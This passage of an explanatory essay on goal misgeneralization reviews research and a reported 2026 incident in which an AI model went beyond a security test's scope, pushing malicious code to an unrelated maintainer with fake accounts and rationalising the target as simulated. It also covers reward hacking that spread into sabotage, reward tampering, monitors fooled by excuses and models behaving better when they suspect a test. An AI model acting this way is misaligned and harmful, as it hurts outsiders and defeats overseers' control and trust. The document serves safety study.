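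The method also assumes that developers can train on the informative levels and that the reward is reliable in them. In a maze, developers only have to move the cheese, but Alice's scheduler would have needed training on something like a pandemic before one happened, with correct feedback about what she would want.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

Developers might instead try to predict which goal a given course of training will produce. For their main analysis in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents. Each learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and 96 of them then learned to reach a second object, which was sometimes the same as the first. Brown and Young then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes it had never seen, in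 100 mazes per pair.

The agents' preferences between these objects were largely consistent, although nothing in training required this. For each agent, the researchers scored every object with the system used to rank chess players, based on the agent's choices in three quarters of the pairs. Across a larger set of 298 agents, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

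Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas colour had mattered more in the maze with the yellow line. Even within one set of experiments, an agent trained on a red cross mostly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly sought red things. Brown and Young used one network design, one type of maze and one training run per agent, and they attribute the preference for shape to the network design.

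Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, agents learned less from the later training. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises those values until the goal object's value reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and agents learn all features equally easily. Training on a red diamond brings red and diamond to 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.25 to red and 0.25 to cross. The agent finishes with red at 0.75, diamond at 0.5 and cross at 0.25. It would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, even though it was most recently rewarded for reaching a cross.

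In the real experiments, some features were easier to learn than others, but agents trained in this order still valued crosses much less than agents trained on the red cross alone. A version of the model that considered only the last stage of training predicted the agents' choices much worse than the full model did. A version that included both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full model. The order therefore had a modest effect, though the researchers suspect that their model does not yet capture it fully. They studied training in stages because developers train the most advanced AI systems, including language models, this way.

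## Does it help that language models already understand human values?

The CoinRun agent may never have learned to pick out a coin. A language model, by contrast, learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains it to act, and it can't do that well without some grasp of what people mean by harm, honesty and help. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes rewarding answers that human or automated graders approve.

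### Concepts that come first

Carlsmith makes the hopeful case in an essay on whether safe AI needs human-like motivations, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. He argues that evolution couldn't make early humans aim at spreading their genes because they had no concept of genes. A language model has a concept of honesty from early on, so training only needs to connect its choices to that concept. Carlsmith accepts that a system can know what honesty means and not care about it, but he thinks that having the concept early makes it more likely to shape the system's goals. He adds that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He argues that people who treat each strange failure as evidence that alignment is hard should also learn from these successes.

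However, a model that has read so much also has many other concepts, including "whatever the graders approve". If a goal only has to point to an existing concept, approval is about as easy to learn as honesty, and the reward may favour it. Suppose graders check 10,000 answers and prefer a flattering falsehood to the truth in 200 of them. A model that aims at honesty would earn less reward on those 200 answers than one that aims at approval. If the graders never made mistakes, both models would earn the same reward, and which goal was learned would depend on inductive bias.

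Something like the approval goal has appeared in practice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that began writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove these habits.

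Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that the models' understanding of human values was still good news. On his reading, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected it to be very hard to build a system that could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, came close, since anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a sensible judgment. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes. Yudkowsky replied that getting values into an AI's preferences is different from getting them into its predictions, and that his institute had always been talking about preferences.

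Developers can use a good judge's verdicts as a training score, but the system they train on that score may still adopt a different goal.

### One bad habit, many others

If training works through concepts a model already has, a narrow lesson could have broad effects. Betley, Tan and colleagues found such effects in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without saying so. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the trained model's answers were then misaligned. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, the rate reached 50% in some cases.

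In a comparison experiment, the assistant's code was the same, but the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This time the misconduct did not spread.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a possible explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a language model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each post-training example would then be evidence about the Assistant's character. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways too, but writing them for a class is helpful.

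Rewards can have the same effect as examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task. They gave a model documents describing some hacks, then trained it on real coding tasks where those hacks worked. As the model learned to hack, it also began to deceive and sabotage. In 12% of test runs, it tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project. When the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it still hacked, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

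Anthropic later trained a larger model on 80 of its real training environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. Reviewers had found that these 80 were open to cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models went nearly as far. Alignment training substantially reduced the problem.

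All these experiments used training that demonstrated or rewarded bad conduct, so they are not cases of goal misgeneralization. But they support part of the hopeful argument, because training seems to act on broad concepts of character. Examples of honesty may therefore bring out a generally honest character, though a few overlooked flaws in the scoring may be enough to make a model generally dishonest.

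Training text about AI also affects how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied how much of the text described AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned choices in their tests from 45% to 9%, while extra documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Post-training weakened these differences but did not remove them.

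The persona explanation may not hold for future models. Anthropic is unsure whether post-training also gives models goals of their own, beyond those of the character they simulate. Developers have been making post-training longer, and Anthropic suspects that this could make models less like characters.

### Trained to answer, trained to refuse

A model can also keep an ability and stop using it, even when its reward is correct. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small language model to show this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They made two copies of each multiple-choice question, labelled "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B", and trained the model to imitate two characters. Alice answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, and Bob does the reverse. After this stage, the model responded as each character about half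 the time.

The researchers next rewarded the model for correct answers, using only A questions, and it became Alice every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to 0. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training on only B questions turned the model into Bob and sharply lowered its accuracy on A questions. The same thing happened when, instead of refusing, each character gave the letter after the correct one, which a model can do reliably only by working out the right answer.

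Some simple mathematics explains the result. Suppose a model is a mixture of fixed policies, where policy *i* has weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> and earns an average reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub> in training. Let *η*<sub>*i*</sub> be the adjustable number that sets the weight, so that *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is proportional to e<sup>*η*<sub>*i*</sub></sup>. If *R* is the average reward of the whole mixture, training changes *η*<sub>*i*</sub> at the rate

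*w*<sub>*i*</sub>(*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − *R*).

Policies that earn less than the best one eventually fade away, whatever they would have done outside training. If policies 1 and 2 tie for the best reward, *r*\*, the gap between their numbers grows at the rate

(*w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub>)(*r*\* − *R*).

This is positive if policy 1 started with more weight, so its lead grows even though the reward does not favour it. If honesty and approval-seeking earn the same reward, training could therefore strengthen whichever one pretraining had made more likely.

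Barzdukas and colleagues don't expect natural failures to look much like theirs, because they put the split into the model themselves. In an ordinary model, training may change the policies as well as the weight given to each. They also built a model that improved on tasks labelled 2025 after training on them, but still did badly on tasks labelled 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks didn't improve its performance on 2027 tasks. If a real model behaved like this, developers could correct it each year and it would still do badly the next.

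### The attack on a real developer

The most closely studied case of a language model acting against its own stated judgement occurred during a security test in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the model's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had no connection to the test, and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that no real-world harm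 resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation. They started from a summary of the model's work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it direct questions. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when left to carry on, it attacked or prepared to attack in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked or prepared to attack in 3 of 25 runs.

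Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in situations where their answers described the attack as harmful. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, including Mythos 5.

### Indifference, excuses or bad rewards

On the simplest reading, Mythos 5 had the concept of harming a real person, but avoiding that harm was either not one of its goals or carried too little weight. Its conduct stayed the same even when its answers changed with the evidence. But a direct question draws attention to harm, which the task does not. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. The instruction not to attack also worked in 22 of 25 runs, so the model gave some weight to something besides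 its task.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour a different explanation, which they call "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often wrote that the developer was simulated, and gave bad reasons for it. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers have in their projects, and a clock showing 2026, which was in fact the current year. The researchers listed 15 such errors, and all of them favoured the conclusion that would let the attack continue. On this account, the model may have had a rule against harming real people and found reasons to think it didn't apply.

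The best evidence for this comes from a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library after testers had wrongly told it that it had no internet access. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from that incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the task. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An automated monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's excuses.

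But a false belief doesn't fully explain the attacks. The imaginary robot that cleaned because it thought cleaning destroyed dirt would stop once it learned that cleaning doesn't. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 kept going after the truth was available to it, and the longer it worked, the more often it answered that the developer was simulated. The belief seems to have resulted from pursuing the task at least as much as it guided that pursuit.

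A third possibility is that training rewarded this behaviour. Anthropic suspects that environments open to cheating were partly responsible. During a month-long review in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for cheating, broken tasks or other faults. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusions help them finish a task, though they call their evidence relatively indirect. If training did reward the behaviour, the training objective was wrong, which is a failure of outer alignment. If the rewards were correct but the model learned "finish the task" instead of the intended "finish the task within its limits", the failure was goal misgeneralization. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause. Biased reasoning did occur in training but did not become more common over time,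 which is some evidence against the rewards having directly encouraged it.

The company itself attributed the earlier incidents to biased reasoning combined with recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, so deceptive alignment does not explain the incidents well.

### Better behaved, or better at spotting tests?

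Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and examined the models' stated reasons in the runs where they refrained.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
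| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did far better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models held back because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models raised it much more often. In support of Anthropic's explanation, its September assessment found that adding alignment training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation kept out of training.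 However, in Anthropic's simulation of the software library incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

A quick experiment on a later model shows how much this awareness can matter. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, telling them it was part of a benchmark of their behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result, which comes from one task, very tentative. If the result holds up, signs of being tested are to Fable 5.2 what red doors were to the maze agent, a feature that accompanied good conduct in the cases people checked and may be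 missing elsewhere.

### Refusal without shared values

Perhaps an AI doesn't need human values to be safe. Carlsmith assumes for the sake of argument that slightly wrong long-term goals would be disastrous in a very powerful AI. He concludes that developers should avoid building AIs with long-term goals of their own, and aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse "rogue" actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. The concepts behind these refusals could be quite unlike human ones. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make, yet many are reliable enough to use. Similarly, the AI would only have to behave safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

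This requires much less from training than instilling a full set of human values, and it removes much of the worry about fragile values. But an AI still has to learn to refuse rogue actions from limited training, and it could learn to refuse only those its graders would notice. Carlsmith acknowledges that his argument doesn't deal with AIs that fake good behaviour. His argument also doesn't ensure that an AI will refuse the first time it really matters, and alien concepts make that harder to predict. An AI that still has long-term goals might also look for a harmful plan that its prohibitions don't cover.

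Mythos 5 also illustrates that a refusal to attack real people doesn't protect them once the AI has persuaded itself that they are simulated. Low attack rates can be misleading too. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 challenges, but mostly because of practical obstacles that a more capable model might overcome.

Even a dependable refusal has to hold many times over. Mythos 5.1 failed in about one run in 300. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent opportunities is

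1 − (299/300)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 96%.

AISI designed its scenarios to tempt the models, so ordinary work should tempt them far less often, and most failures would not be catastrophic. But failures can do more harm as AIs become more capable. Carlsmith thinks the approach might work even for AIs smarter than humans, but he calls relying on it extremely dangerous. He would rather use it with earlier systems, get their help with safety research, and then move quickly to something better.
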